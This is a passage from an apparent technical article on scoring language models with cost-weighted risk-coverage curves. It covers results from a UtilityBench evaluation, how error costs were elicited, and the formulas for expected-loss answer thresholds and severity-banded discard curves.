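| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 76.8% | 0.823 |
| MiMo V2.5, without thinking | 60.5% | 82.1% | 71.3% | 0.748 |
| MiMo V2.5, with thinking | 73.7% | 57.6% | 65.6% | 0.691 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly than Gemini 3.6 Flash but had a lower UtilityAUC. One unanswerable question describes a woman with trembling hands and asks which of four drugs is best, without giving a diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a drug, while Gemini refused to answer. Thinking raised MiMo's accuracy on the answerable questions but lowered its UtilityAUC. With thinking, UtilityAUC barely changed for two other models and rose for a third.

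However, unequal costs aren't needed to explain these reversals. They already appear in the fourth column, which gives every question equal weight and counts a justified refusal as correct. That column ranks Gemini above GPT-5.6 Sol, and MiMo without thinking above MiMo with thinking. These results are therefore strong evidence that a test should include unanswerable questions, but weak evidence that differences in cost between questions change which model is best.

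### Weighting the curve by cost

One solution is to keep the discard curve and replace the loss of 1 for an error with the error's cost. This needs no new theory, since the curve accepts any loss. It works for systems A and B, whose cost-weighted AURCs are 1.25 and 9.67.

It requires a cost for every test question, on one scale. In *UtilityBench*, several language models compared questions in groups of four and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model turned these choices into costs from 0.07 to 104.7, with the median set at 2. For 1,500 of the questions, 25 students made the same kind of comparison, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the language models' ranking, which is fair agreement about order. But a cost-weighted average also depends on the sizes of the costs, which the correlation doesn't test, and a few questions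 with costs near 100 can dominate it.

The uncertainty score has to change as well. If an answer has probability p of being right and causes a loss L if wrong, its expected loss is (1 − p)L, so a model that ranks its answers only by p may do badly on the new curve even if every p is correct. Ranking by expected loss requires an estimate of L before the outcome is known, and current models don't seem to estimate it well. When *UtilityBench* prompted four models to consider the consequences of a mistake before answering, only one achieved a higher UtilityAUC than with a plain instruction to refuse when unsure.

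Expected cost also ignores the value of being right. *UtilityBench* gives the example of one answer with a 10% chance of being right and a cost of 0.1, and another with a 90% chance and a cost of 1. Their expected costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so the cost-weighted curve retains the first answer longer, though it is almost certainly wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 point, the expected values are 0.01 and 0.80, and the second is clearly the one to retain. A full accounting therefore also needs a value for right answers and a price for refusals. With the benchmark's price of 2, the model should answer an answerable question only if

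p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L).

This threshold is 94% for a cost of 50, while for any cost up to 2 the model should always answer.

An analyst who can't assign a numerical severity to each error can sort the questions into a few bands of severity and draw a separate discard curve for each, as with storm and storm-free pixels. Someone still has to decide which questions are dangerous, and the smaller bands will have wide intervals. But system B's confident mistake about the drug dose would appear near the start of the ranking in the most severe band, where it would not be counted alongside minor errors.
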